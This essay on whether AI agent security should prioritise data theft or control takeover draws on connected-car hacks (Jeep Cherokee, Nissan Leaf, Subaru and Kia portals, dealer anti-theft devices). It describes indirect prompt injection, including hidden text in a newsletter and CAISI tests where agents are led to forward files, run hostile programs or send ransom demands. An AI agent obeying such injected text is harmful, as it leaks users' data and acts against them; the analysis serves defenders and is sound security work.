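# Should AI agent security put data theft or hijacking first? Lessons from attacks on connected cars

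## Data theft and control takeover in cars and AI agents

A connected car has its own mobile data link to its maker's servers, which lets the owner find, lock or start it from a phone. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions as well as answer questions. It may search a mailbox, run code, pay an invoice or switch on a heater. Because both hold private information and can act in the world, an attacker may break into either to steal data or to take control.

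Data theft, or exfiltration, means that information leaves the system and reaches someone not entitled to it. Control takeover means that the attacker makes the car or agent do something, such as unlock a door, delete a file or pay a bill. Governments and companies already make roughly this distinction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a US rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, gives two dangers: a foreign state could extract sensitive data from the cars or manipulate them remotely. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names "rogue actions" and "sensitive data disclosure" as the two major risks for agents.

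### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms to information into three types. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definitions. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information. A loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction. Availability is lost when people cannot reach or use the information or system they need.

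Data theft is a loss of confidentiality. The owner may still have every record, and the car still drives. Control takeover is a loss of integrity or availability. A forged unlock command is a failure of integrity, because the car acts on information that nobody with authority sent, while an engine that will not start is a failure of availability. These categories fit takeover less closely than theft, because NIST wrote its definitions for information and, for simplicity, left running programs out of the rating. A brake that engages at a stranger's command is plainly worse than a false record, even though the command that triggers it is a false record.

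Confidentiality, integrity and availability have no fixed order of priority. NIST has organisations rate the potential harm from a loss of each as low, moderate or high, where "high" covers severe or catastrophic harm, including loss of life. In one of its worked examples, a police body rates its investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. In another, the managers of a power plant that supplies a military base see no harm in the disclosure of live sensor readings but rate both integrity and availability high. A connected car needs confidentiality most for its location history, but integrity and availability most for its brakes. An AI agent with access to both a mailbox and a bank account has similarly mixed priorities.

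### How a connected car works

When an owner taps "unlock" in the carmaker's phone app, the app sends the request to the carmaker's servers. The servers check the account and send a command over the mobile network to the telematics unit, the car's modem and communications computer. That unit verifies the command and puts it on the CAN bus, the internal network over which the car's control units exchange commands. A control unit in the door then releases the lock. Other units on the network control the brakes, steering and engine. A typical connected car has hundreds of control units, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The entertainment system, with its touchscreen, voice assistant, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, is another computer in the car.

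A car's telematics, meaning its mobile connection and the servers behind it, carries commands to the car and data back to the carmaker. An attacker can steal data from the servers, which hold records for many cars, or from the app, the telematics unit or the entertainment system, and can send commands through the same places. The attacker may take over an owner's account, find a server that doesn't check who is making a request, or get in through a network port that a manufacturer left open on the entertainment system for maintenance. Someone inside the car can also use its diagnostic socket.

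The CAN bus matters most for control because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such in-vehicle networks typically trust every connected device by default. An attacker who can write to the bus may have few checks left to defeat. A remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee made this danger famous in 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that telematics was one of the main ways for a hostile state to reach both a car's data and the systems that move it.

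Wang and colleagues collected 649 confirmed software flaws, 592 of them from eight contests in China between January 2023 and April 2024, in which teams attacked 48 cars from 19 makers. They judged that 84% of the flaws involved a leak of private data and that 38% could lead to "control hijacking", meaning unauthorised control of critical functions such as steering or braking. Most of the flaws that could give control could also expose data (218 of 247, by the threat codes in their table).

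The overlap is approximate because the table gives a single code to all flaws of one type in one component. The 38% is also probably too low for control takeover in the wider sense. Unlocking a car counts as a separate threat, and none of the 245 flaws in carmakers' servers is coded as control takeover, even though the servers handle remote commands. The figures also describe what skilled teams could find in contests of about 15 days, so they are no guide to what criminals choose to do.

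### How an AI agent works

Agents have no single standard design, but Díaz and colleagues describe one that fits most of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a plumber's email and book a visit. Software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, relevant notes from memory and any outside material into one text, called the context. The model uses the context to produce a plan, usually a series of steps. For each step, the model selects a tool, and the software runs it through an integration, which is a connection to one of the user's accounts, such as mail, calendar, files or a bank, or perhaps to devices in the house. The software adds the result of each step to the context, the model revises its plan, and the loop continues until the agent shows the user an answer. The agent may also store something in memory for next time.

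An AI agent can leak data through any tool that reaches outside systems. It can send the data in an email, and Díaz and colleagues also mention that it can visit a web address with private data inside it. The agent's on-screen answer can also leak data if it contains an image link, because the link can send information out when the app loads the picture.

An AI agent should take commands only from its user and developer, but any text that reaches its context can also carry commands, including an email, a web page, a document or an old note in memory. Tools can feed commands to the agent as well as carry out its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The six agencies conclude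 that every component of an agent widens the area open to attack.

Agents differ most from cars in how they receive commands. To unlock a car remotely, a stranger has to get past a check on who is sending the command, or find a car that has no such check. An agent receives both data and commands as text through the same channel, and a large part of its job is reading text written by strangers.

### Indirect prompt injection

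Suppose a gardening club emails a newsletter to its members. As a joke, the editor adds a line in white text on the white page, asking any AI program that reads the newsletter to end its summary with a compliment to the club's marrows. A member who hasn't noticed the line asks an agent for a summary. The software puts the whole newsletter, including the white line, into the agent's context, and the agent ends its summary by praising the marrows.

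That is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. The result is an instruction hijack, in which the agent follows the attacker's text instead of its user's wishes. The user is the victim and the attacker needs no access to the agent, unlike in a direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it.

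The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Engineers fixed that flaw by submitting input in a form that the database never treats as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give less weight to instructions in outside material, or by marking that material as data. But David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix the weakness completely, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real powers that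 an outsider can trick it into misusing.

The damage depends on those powers. The gardening club's agent could only write a summary, so the worst result was a silly sentence. For an agent with tools, David C says designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Two meanings of "hijacking"

In AI security, "hijacking" often refers to how an attack is carried out rather than what it achieves. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection. In CAISI's tests, an agent encounters hostile instructions while doing a legitimate task. It counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, whatever that task is.

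In car security, "hijacking" often refers to an outcome in which the attacker operates the car. Wang and colleagues counted "control hijacking" in this sense, but they also use "traffic hijacking" and "DNS hijacking" for routes of attack that intercept a car's communications. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, uses the word in both senses. A poisoned calendar invitation "hijacks the assistant", and the paper's example of a life-threatening result is someone remotely hijacking a car while its owner is driving.

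The two meanings differ because an instruction hijack can lead to data theft and nothing else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a briefing from an AI industry body, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that direct an agent to forward sensitive messages from the inbox to the attacker, without changing any files or moving any money. CAISI tested a similar case, in which the attacker tried to make the agent send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Another CAISI test combined data theft with other harm. The agent was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

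Either outcome can also come about with no instruction hijack at all.

| | Data theft | Control takeover |
|---|---|---|
| By instruction hijack | In the Frontier Model Forum's example, hidden text in an email leads an agent to forward private messages. | In a CAISI test, hidden text leads an agent to download and run a hostile program. |
| By another route | In the collection of Wang and colleagues, poor permission checks on carmakers' servers expose private data. | In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker breaks into a minor tool and uses an agent's permissions to approve payments. |

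Asking whether exfiltration or hijacking is the greater danger therefore compares an outcome with a route, unless the speaker has defined the terms. Brodt and colleagues criticise a similar confusion over "prompt injection", which has become a catch-all for both attack methods and their results. They treat injection as the attacker's "initial access" and place data exfiltration and unauthorised transactions in a final stage, "actions on objective".

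Google's two risks, rogue actions and data disclosure, can also overlap. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, defines a rogue action as an operation that does not match the user's intent. Forwarding a user's inbox to a stranger fits that definition and also discloses data. Díaz and colleagues use an agent that leaks data after reading a malicious email as an example of a rogue action. It is clearer to classify an attack by its result. If a stranger has learned something and nothing else has changed, the result is data theft, even though the agent had to send a message. If the attacker has also changed, destroyed or started something, the result is a control takeover as well.

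Measurements of attacks on AI agents are also misleading when they cover only how the attacker gets in and not the harm that follows. In tests on a model released in October 2024, CAISI found that five hostile tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. That rate is now only of historical interest. The average combined tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious script, and success rates varied widely between tasks. CAISI warned that a large theft of data deserves attention even if the success rate is low.

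Defenders with limited resources have to choose whether to protect AI agents first against data theft or against control takeover. Specialists do not agree on an order, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the two dangers "equally concerning". Blocking the instruction hijack itself would remove much of the need to choose, since it can lead to either outcome. But if David C is right that some injections will always get through, defenders still have to decide whether to restrict first the agent's access to private data and the channels that could send that data out, or its ability to change things.

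## The Jeep Cherokee of 2015: remote control of a moving car

The strongest case for putting control takeover first is a demonstration on a highway near St Louis in July 2015. Two researchers disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it in traffic. They were ten miles away, according to ITS International (2015). Data theft seldom puts anyone in such immediate physical danger. Within days the Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The attack built on five years of research that carmakers had largely discounted because much of it seemed to need someone inside the car.

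### The university experiments of 2010 and 2011

Research on car hacking largely began with *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego. They connected to a car's internal network, the CAN bus, and sent their own commands. They could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who could plug a computer into a car could just as easily cut its brake lines.

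A year later, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the team (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues) called the criticism "justifiable" and tested whether an attacker could take control of a car without physically connecting to it. They gained control through each of four routes: mechanics' diagnostic equipment, a doctored CD, Bluetooth and the car's mobile connection. The mobile route worked at any distance, which they demonstrated by breaking into two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and making both chime with a single command.

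The same access also let the researchers steal data. They had a car post its location online at intervals, recorded conversations in the cabin and sent the recordings to their own servers. In another test, they unlocked a car, started its engine and defeated its anti-theft system so that an accomplice with no technical skill could drive it without a key.

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that nearly all the flaws lay where code from different organisations met. Carmakers bought finished components from suppliers, often without seeing the source code, and could not easily check whether the combined system was secure. Integrations in AI agents similarly connect products built by different companies.

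These results answered the critics but led to no public recall. The researchers did not name the car or publish their code. They reported the flaw privately to its maker, General Motors, and to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Wired (2015) later found that General Motors took nearly five years to protect its cars fully. The company first had its mobile carrier stop the cars from connecting to any server except the company's own. That block failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts, and the researchers repeated their attack for television programmes in 2012 and 2014. General Motors finally sent the cars a software update over the mobile network between November 2014 and early 2015. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, blamed the industry's lack of a system for responding to such flaws, rather than negligence at one company.

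### How Miller and Valasek reached the Jeep's controls

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, met the same objection. As they recall in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015), they had earlier controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a physical connection. They could even turn the steering wheel, because newer cars let computers steer for parking and lane keeping. Toyota replied in 2013 that the industry focused on preventing remote wireless attacks, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure". The two researchers then looked for a car they could attack remotely.

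Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek compared the designs of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had plenty of wireless connections, a simple internal layout and many computer-controlled features. Its entertainment system, Uconnect, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses. One bus linked the brakes, steering, engine and transmission, and the other linked the doors, seats and heating.

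The attack had two stages. In the first, Miller and Valasek ran their own programs on the entertainment system's main processor, through a service that accepted outside connections without checking who was making them. They initially did this over the car's Wi-Fi, with a range of about 32 metres. They then found that any device on the same mobile carrier could reach the service from anywhere in the United States. The driver did not have to click on anything or plug anything in.

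This first stage gave them the car's location and control of its radio, fans and screen, but not its brakes or steering, because the main processor could not send commands over the CAN buses. A second chip did that. In the second stage, they used the main processor to replace that chip's software with a modified version, which let them send commands to the rest of the car.

The Jeep was easier to track than to control. The researchers called running programs on the entertainment system "trivial". They reported the open service to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 and their control of the CAN buses in March 2015. The five months between the reports give a rough idea of how much extra work control took, although the researchers may have made each discovery some time before reporting it.

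### What they could do, and at what speed

*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a 2016 public warning from the FBI and NHTSA, divides the attack's effects by speed. At any speed, the researchers could control the door locks, indicators, rev counter, radio and heating, and access the satellite navigation. They could shut down the engine, disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel only at about 5 to 10 miles per hour.

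The most dangerous effects worked only at low speed because of the Jeep's own design. They relied on commands that mechanics use for tests and repairs, which most of the car's control units ignored at higher speeds. The Jeep also handled forged commands better than the Prius. When the Prius's brakes received conflicting instructions, they followed whichever came more often, so the researchers could brake the car by flooding the network. When the Jeep received conflicting instructions, it switched off its automatic braking or parking feature. Valasek and Miller found a way around this for the steering, but it worked only at low speed.

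The attack was dangerous despite these limits. The July 2015 demonstration took place on Interstate 64 with the Wired journalist Andy Greenberg at the wheel. In his account, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, he lost drive on the highway and narrowly escaped a collision with a lorry. He then left the highway and restarted the Jeep, and the experiment continued in an empty lot. The researchers cut the brakes only later, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. The FBI's list does not mention the transmission, yet losing it in fast traffic, which required no control of the brakes or steering, was probably the most dangerous event of the day.

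The following year Miller and Valasek turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 miles per hour, according to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*. That test is evidence of what the Jeep's internal network would allow, but not of what a distant attacker could do.

Few people could have developed the original attack. The report came out of three years of research into car security, and the US defence research agency DARPA had funded the pair's earlier work. The study of the Jeep itself took "several months", according to the FBI. Fiat Chrysler said the attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The physical access was needed to develop the method, but an attacker who already had the method did not have to go near the victim's car.

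The attack was much easier to repeat than to invent. In one survey of the mobile network, Miller and Valasek found 2,695 vehicles that seemed vulnerable, only 21 of which turned up twice. Because there were so few repeat sightings, they estimated that the total was much larger, between 292,000 and 471,000. The recall later showed that even this was too low. They also warned that someone could write a worm, a program that would spread from car to car on its own. Cutting brake lines harms one car at a time, so the comparison critics had made in 2010 between that and hacking a car no longer held.

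### The recall and the separation of in-car networks

Fiat Chrysler released a software fix on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired published its article. On 22 July the mobile carrier closed the long-range route into the cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), Fiat Chrysler said it was recalling 1,416,376 vehicles to protect its customers, without conceding that they had a defect. By then, the company said, an attacker would have to be within about 30 metres, and only the roughly 3% of owners who paid for Wi-Fi in the car were still at risk.

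NHTSA considered the danger serious enough for a recall anyway. It said that an attacker could reach critical controls, the number of vehicles was huge, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners USB drives with updated software that made the car refuse incoming connections. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) counts 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as remedied by July 2017, or almost 99%. That total includes some vehicles that needed no repair.

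A more lasting change came in the design of new cars. Many manufacturers learned from the Jeep attack and divided the car's internal network into zones with a central gateway between them, according to Securelist's *Modern vehicle cybersecurity trends*, an August 2025 article from the security company Kaspersky. The gateway is a computer that inspects messages between zones and blocks those that should not cross. An attacker who breaks into the entertainment system should then be unable to reach the brakes and steering. Securelist believes this has made attacks on safety functions much more difficult.

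Kaspersky also credits two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates. Manufacturers dropped several older models in 2024, including the petrol Porsche Macan, because their designs predated the rules. Kaspersky sells a gateway itself, so its praise for gateways should be read with some caution. It also says the protection is incomplete. Many cars of the Jeep's generation have mobile connections and largely undivided networks, and Kaspersky expects no serious security updates for them.

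### The Nissan Leaf demonstration of 2025

*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes an attack by a team at the security company PCAutomotive on a Leaf made in 2020, after the Jeep recall. The team bought parts on eBay and from a scrapyard in Budapest, and assembled the car's electronics on a bench.

The attack on the Nissan Leaf began over Bluetooth, so the attacker had to be near the car once. The team then made its access survive a restart and controlled the car over the internet. It could track the car's location, take pictures of its screen and record people talking inside, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). It could also operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. It did not gain control of the accelerator or brakes, according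 to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025).

The Leaf had stronger barriers than the Jeep. In both cars, a separate chip sent the entertainment system's messages to the rest of the car. The Leaf's chip rejected modified software, so the team had to find another flaw to take it over. A gateway of the kind that Securelist recommends sat behind that chip. It blocked some messages but let too many through, including the one that turned the wheel. The researchers listed this poor filtering among ten weaknesses used in the attack.

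| | Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Nissan Leaf, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | Mobile network, from anywhere in the US | Bluetooth, from near the car |
| Data exposed | Location | Location, screen contents, conversations |
| Steering | At low speed | Parked or moving |
| Brakes | Disabled at low speed | No control |
| Engine or accelerator | Engine stopped at low speed; transmission cut on the highway | No control |
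| Reported effort | Several months, after years of related research | More than a year |

CyberInsider gives the figure of more than a year for the Leaf. The two estimates of effort are not strictly comparable, since Miller and Valasek brought tools and experience from earlier cars, and neither source gives the hours spent. But the Leaf attack was plainly no easier, and it would have been far harder to use on many cars at once, because someone would have had to visit each one. Its spying was more intrusive, though, and its control of the steering was in one respect more serious than the Jeep attack's. A gateway's protection depends on which messages it permits.

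Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024, almost six months after the team first reported them. It declined to tell SecurityWeek which countermeasures it had taken.

### Has anyone done it maliciously?

Fortune (2015) reported that, as of July 2015, Fiat Chrysler knew of no unlawful remote hack of any of its vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the opening record of the regulator's inquiry, listed the researchers' demonstration but no complaints, crashes or injuries from the agency's own files. Savage told Wired that he had seen no sign that criminals had discovered the General Motors flaw. Ten years later, Securelist wrote that deliberate attacks on the safety of vehicles had "not become a widespread reality yet".

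None of these accounts includes a confirmed malicious takeover of a moving private car, but they do not prove that it has never happened. Three of them date from 2015, and "widespread" does not rule out isolated cases. A takeover might also look like a mechanical fault, and the FBI advises drivers who suspect a takeover to have the manufacturer or a dealer examine the car. Savage admitted that skilled hackers working for a government could have used the General Motors flaw without anyone noticing.

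Attackers are clearly interested in cars. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported attacks on the connected-car industry in 2025, about two thirds of them on telematics and cloud servers. Takeovers on the road must be rare for some reason other than a lack of interest, and there are two main possible explanations.

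One view is that the danger was exaggerated, because hardly anyone has a reason to hijack a moving car. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* argues that steering a car without seeing the road is useless except for causing random harm, and that recorded conversations and locations are worth much more. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues had similarly called mass sabotage of brakes "highly speculative" and thought theft and surveillance were closer to what attackers were known to want. Securelist adds that criminals have no good way to make money from attacks on individual cars and run a high risk of getting caught.

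The other explanation is that the response worked. The carrier closed the Jeep's long-range route a day after the article appeared, before Miller and Valasek published their full report, so criminals never had a chance to copy the attack from a distance. The recall then reached nearly every affected vehicle, and gateways made newer cars harder to attack.

The General Motors case favours the first explanation, though not decisively. Stephen Checkoway, one of the researchers, estimated that several million of the company's cars probably remained open to a remote takeover for nearly five years, yet no attack came to light. The company's attempts at protection kept failing during that time, so they can't fully explain the lack of known attacks. But the details stayed secret, so a criminal would have had to rediscover them.

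For an attack on a single car, lack of motive is the better explanation. A murderer or stalker might have a motive, though they also have simpler methods. But a hostile state might want to stop hundreds of thousands of cars at once, and a criminal might threaten to do so unless the manufacturer paid. The Jeep flaw made such an attack conceivable, so the quick response probably did remove a real danger, even if nobody was preparing to exploit the flaw.

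The danger could return through other connections. Al Bawaba's *Grand theft telematics* carries a Kaspersky announcement about weaknesses in a contractor's systems that could have let an intruder manipulate critical functions across a whole set of connected vehicles. In February 2026, Kaspersky ICS CERT called it "only a matter of time" before attacks on cars' onboard computers become commonplace. Kaspersky sells protection, and the record since 2010 gives little support for its forecast where moving cars are concerned. But that record mostly reflects attackers' decisions not to interfere with moving cars, and a single attacker who decided otherwise could exploit a flaw that reaches a million vehicles.

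## Carmakers' online accounts, 2022–2026: one flaw exposes location and door locks

Miller and Valasek had to replace the software on a chip inside the Jeep to reach its brakes, but an attacker can unlock a car's doors without modifying the car. The carmaker runs a service that unlocks cars for their owners, and an attacker can use it by impersonating the owner or an employee with authority over the car. A gateway inside the car does not prevent this, because the carmaker's own service sends the unlock command.

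Carmakers opened this route when they connected their cars to phone apps, dealers' websites and outside suppliers. An early example was a 2022 flaw at SiriusXM, which supplied connected services to several makes. The Record's *Researchers find bugs allowing access, remote control of cars* reports that the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues could locate, unlock and start any connected Honda, Nissan, Infiniti or Acura using only its vehicle identification number (VIN), which a passer-by can read through the windscreen. They could also use it to look up the owner's name, address, phone number and email address.

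Curry's group looked at more than a dozen car companies in that period. In *Hacking Kia*, Curry estimates that the flaws they found would have let an attacker locate, unlock and start 15.5 million vehicles.

### Subaru's staff website

Curry bought his mother a 2023 Subaru Impreza after she promised to let him try to hack it, which he did in November 2024. *Hacking Subaru* describes how he first tested the owner's phone app and found no flaws in it, because Subaru's servers properly checked who was allowed to command each car. He then looked for tools used by Subaru's staff. With Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, he found the website where employees managed Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service.

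The site's password-reset function did not check who was making the request. Its second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it. The two researchers took over an employee's account and could then look up almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker could find a particular person's car with a surname and ZIP code, or with just an email address, phone number or licence plate.

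The website held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within five metres, which is enough to tell one house from the next. Curry exported about 1,600 positions for his mother's Impreza, each recorded when she started the engine or used a remote command. He had not known Subaru was collecting them, although the family had apparently agreed to it when they bought the car. The site also exposed home addresses, emergency contacts, the last four digits of payment cards, previous owners and records of customer support calls.

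The same employee account also let an attacker lock or unlock a car and start or stop its engine from anywhere. To check that no hidden safeguard would block this, the researchers asked a friend for her licence plate, added themselves to her car as authorised users, waited a few minutes and sent an unlock command. She filmed the car unlocking. Subaru did not notify her when the researchers joined her account or when they unlocked her car.

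Curry reported the flaw shortly before midnight on 20 November, and Subaru had fixed it by four the next afternoon. He writes that nobody exploited it maliciously, but that is hard to confirm from outside the company, and perhaps from inside too. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because such searches are part of the job. An intruder using an employee's account would have looked much the same. The fix addressed only access by outsiders, and Curry doubts that a company can really secure a system that gives its staff such broad access by default.

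### Kia and the dealers' tools

Kia had made a similar mistake with its website for dealers, which let them connect newly sold cars to buyers' accounts. In June 2024, Curry and four others discovered that a member of the public could register on the site, and that Kia's servers then accepted the new account as a dealer's.

The researchers could take over a Kia in about 30 seconds using its licence plate, which an outside service could convert into a VIN. This worked whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected services. The dealer tools disclosed the owner's name, phone number, email address and home address. The researchers then used the email address to help make themselves the car's main user, so stealing data was a step towards controlling the car. Curry notes that Kia did not notify the victim of the change.

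An attacker could do more with newer cars. According to Curry's list of affected vehicles, an attacker could locate every 2014 model but could not send commands to any of them. For 2025 models, an attacker could locate and unlock every one, start all but one, and view the cameras on some. Over those eleven years, Kia had added commands to a service that already reported the car's location, so the same weak check came to protect more functions.

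Kia took longer than Subaru to fix the flaw. The researchers reported it on 11 June and sent four reminders, one with a screenshot of a tool they had built to demonstrate the attack. Kia replied on 14 August that it had fixed the problem. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously.

A year later, at the hacker conference DEF CON 33 in Las Vegas, Eaton Zveare and Roshan Piyush of the security company Traceable by Harness described a still more powerful dealer account. Their talk, *Unexpected Connections* (Zveare and Piyush, 2025), covered a platform used by more than 1,000 American dealers and owned by a carmaker they called only "a top automaker". Flaws in the platform let them create a national administrator account, a rank the carmaker reserved for a few people at head office.

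Anyone using the national administrator account could find a car from its owner's name, reassign it and start its engine. They could also identify a car's owner from the VIN on the windscreen, and act as any other user of the platform, including a dealership's owner, without going through that person's two-step login. Zveare also found financial data and the live positions of rental and courtesy cars, and he could have cancelled shipments of new cars to dealers, according to Jalopnik's *White Hat Hacker Exploits Flaw To Unlock Cars And Data*. Cancelling shipments would also be a control takeover, though it doesn't involve any car's electronics.

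### The two carmakers of November 2026

Shah and Curry each published an account of their latest work on 7 November 2026. Curry's account, *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026), covers two companies that asked him not to name them. He would normally have resisted the request, but he thought their security staff already had enough work.

The two companies' phone apps used the same commercial login software, set up in nearly the same way. Shah and Curry found a way to run their own programs on the servers that handled customer logins, which let them create a valid login for any customer. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one of the weaknesses was a default administrator password and that the researchers used test cars.

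A login of this kind gave an attacker the same access as the owner's app. The attacker could see the car's location, mileage, fuel or battery level and tyre pressures, and whether the doors and windows were open. Depending on the model and the owner's subscription, the attacker could also lock and unlock the doors and start and stop the engine.

Shah's account, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026), covers the Australian systems of a single carmaker, presumably one of the two. He owned one of its cars and wanted to know what his app was connecting to. In Australia, anyone can easily look up a car's VIN from its number plate on public registration websites. Shah could then use the VIN to find the owner's account and email address in a staff tool that the carmaker had left on the open internet. Many of the tool's functions required only access keys that the company had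 left in the web page's code.

Shah and Curry found personal data much easier to reach than the door locks. The staff tool could switch on features in a car and add a second user to someone's account, but it could not give them remote control. For that they needed an owner's login, so they spent another two weeks studying the system that issued logins. They found a test system's administrator password in code that anyone could download. The carmaker had put considerable effort into a filter to keep outsiders away from its login servers, and the researchers spent days getting past it.

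Curry and Shah describe the timing and reach of the flaw differently. Curry dates the discovery to early 2026, while Shah says they worked on it together in July. Shah's title refers to cars "in most of the world". Curry says that the affected systems served several regions, but that the pair tested the complete attack only on American accounts and cars. Worldwide reach is therefore a reasonable inference, but they did not demonstrate it. Both carmakers fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report and replaced the exposed passwords.

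### One login for data and commands

| Case | Where the flaw was | What the attacker had to know | Data exposed | Commands available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru, 2024 | Staff website | Surname and ZIP code, or email, phone number or plate | A year of locations, address, contacts, partial card number | Lock, unlock, start, stop |
| Kia, 2024 | Dealer website | Licence plate | Location, name, address, phone, email | Lock, unlock, start, stop, horn and lights on most newer models |
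| Unnamed carmaker, 2025 | Dealer platform | Owner's name, or the VIN | Owner's details, financial data, courtesy cars' locations | Unlock, start |
| Two unnamed carmakers, 2026 | Login servers | Number plate, in Shah's account | Location, condition of the car, email | Lock, unlock, start, stop |

An owner's account normally reaches one or two cars, while an employee's or dealer's may reach every customer's car, because staff have to activate new cars and help customers who have locked themselves out. But Subaru, at least, protected its staff site less carefully than its customer app, and Curry was able to break into the site but not the app.

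The servers also failed to check whether a user was entitled to act for someone else. Kia's servers accepted a stranger as a dealer, and Subaru's would reset an employee's password for anyone who asked. In every case the attacker could identify a victim from information that is hardly secret, such as a name or number plate, and the victim did not have to approve anything. A carmaker has to make these checks on its own servers because an attacker can alter anything that runs in a browser or on a phone. The services that AI agents use have to do the same.

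In all four cases, the intruder gained access to both data and commands because the carmakers had put both behind a single login. Any improvement to that login protects against both data theft and control takeover, so there is little reason to put one first when securing it. Carmakers still have to choose what a person can do after logging in, and at that stage the data was more exposed than the commands. At Subaru, the location history appeared as soon as Curry searched for a car, but he had to add himself as a user before he could unlock one. Shah's staff tool disclosed owners' details but could not open a door. Many older Kias could be tracked but not sent commands. Servers can also leak data without exposing commands, as Volkswagen's did with location records in 2024.

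Requiring extra proof before a car acts on a command does little good if the first login reveals that proof. Subaru's app sends a PIN with each unlock request, but the staff website showed customers' PINs along with their addresses. Even a defender who cares only about preventing hijacking therefore has a reason to protect data.

These logins gave access to the same commands as an ordinary owner's app, which could not steer a car or apply its brakes. The likely harm was theft, harassment or a car that would not start, rather than a crash. Exposing a year of someone's location history looks serious by comparison. A person hiding from a former partner has more to fear from that history than from an unlocked door, and no software update can undo the exposure once someone has copied the data.

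### An anti-theft device that the carmaker did not choose

A flaw in a carmaker's central server puts many cars at risk, but the carmaker can fix it for all of them at once. The owners of the affected Subarus didn't have to do anything. Drivers whose cars had KARR, an anti-theft system that dealers wire in before sale, were less fortunate.

In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six add-on products that let a phone control a car over Bluetooth. Three were well protected, but the other three, including KARR, had serious flaws in how they recognised an authorised phone. Depending on the product, these devices may connect to the door locks, horn, lights, ignition, immobiliser and CAN bus, so they may give an attacker a way around the carmaker's own security.

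Dealer-installed anti-theft devices left at least 2.2 million cars vulnerable, according to UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers*. Most of the cars came from Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep dealerships in Southern California from 2017 onwards. Anyone within Bluetooth range could lock or unlock the doors or immobilise the engine.

Many drivers did not know they had the device. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026) explains that a dealer might install it and the buyer never activate it, but an inactive unit still accepted a Bluetooth command to wake up. The devices also broadcast their presence over Bluetooth. People who map Bluetooth signals collect these broadcasts in shared databases, and Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the databases to find a particular car. Here, too, the same product exposed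 both a car's location and its door locks.

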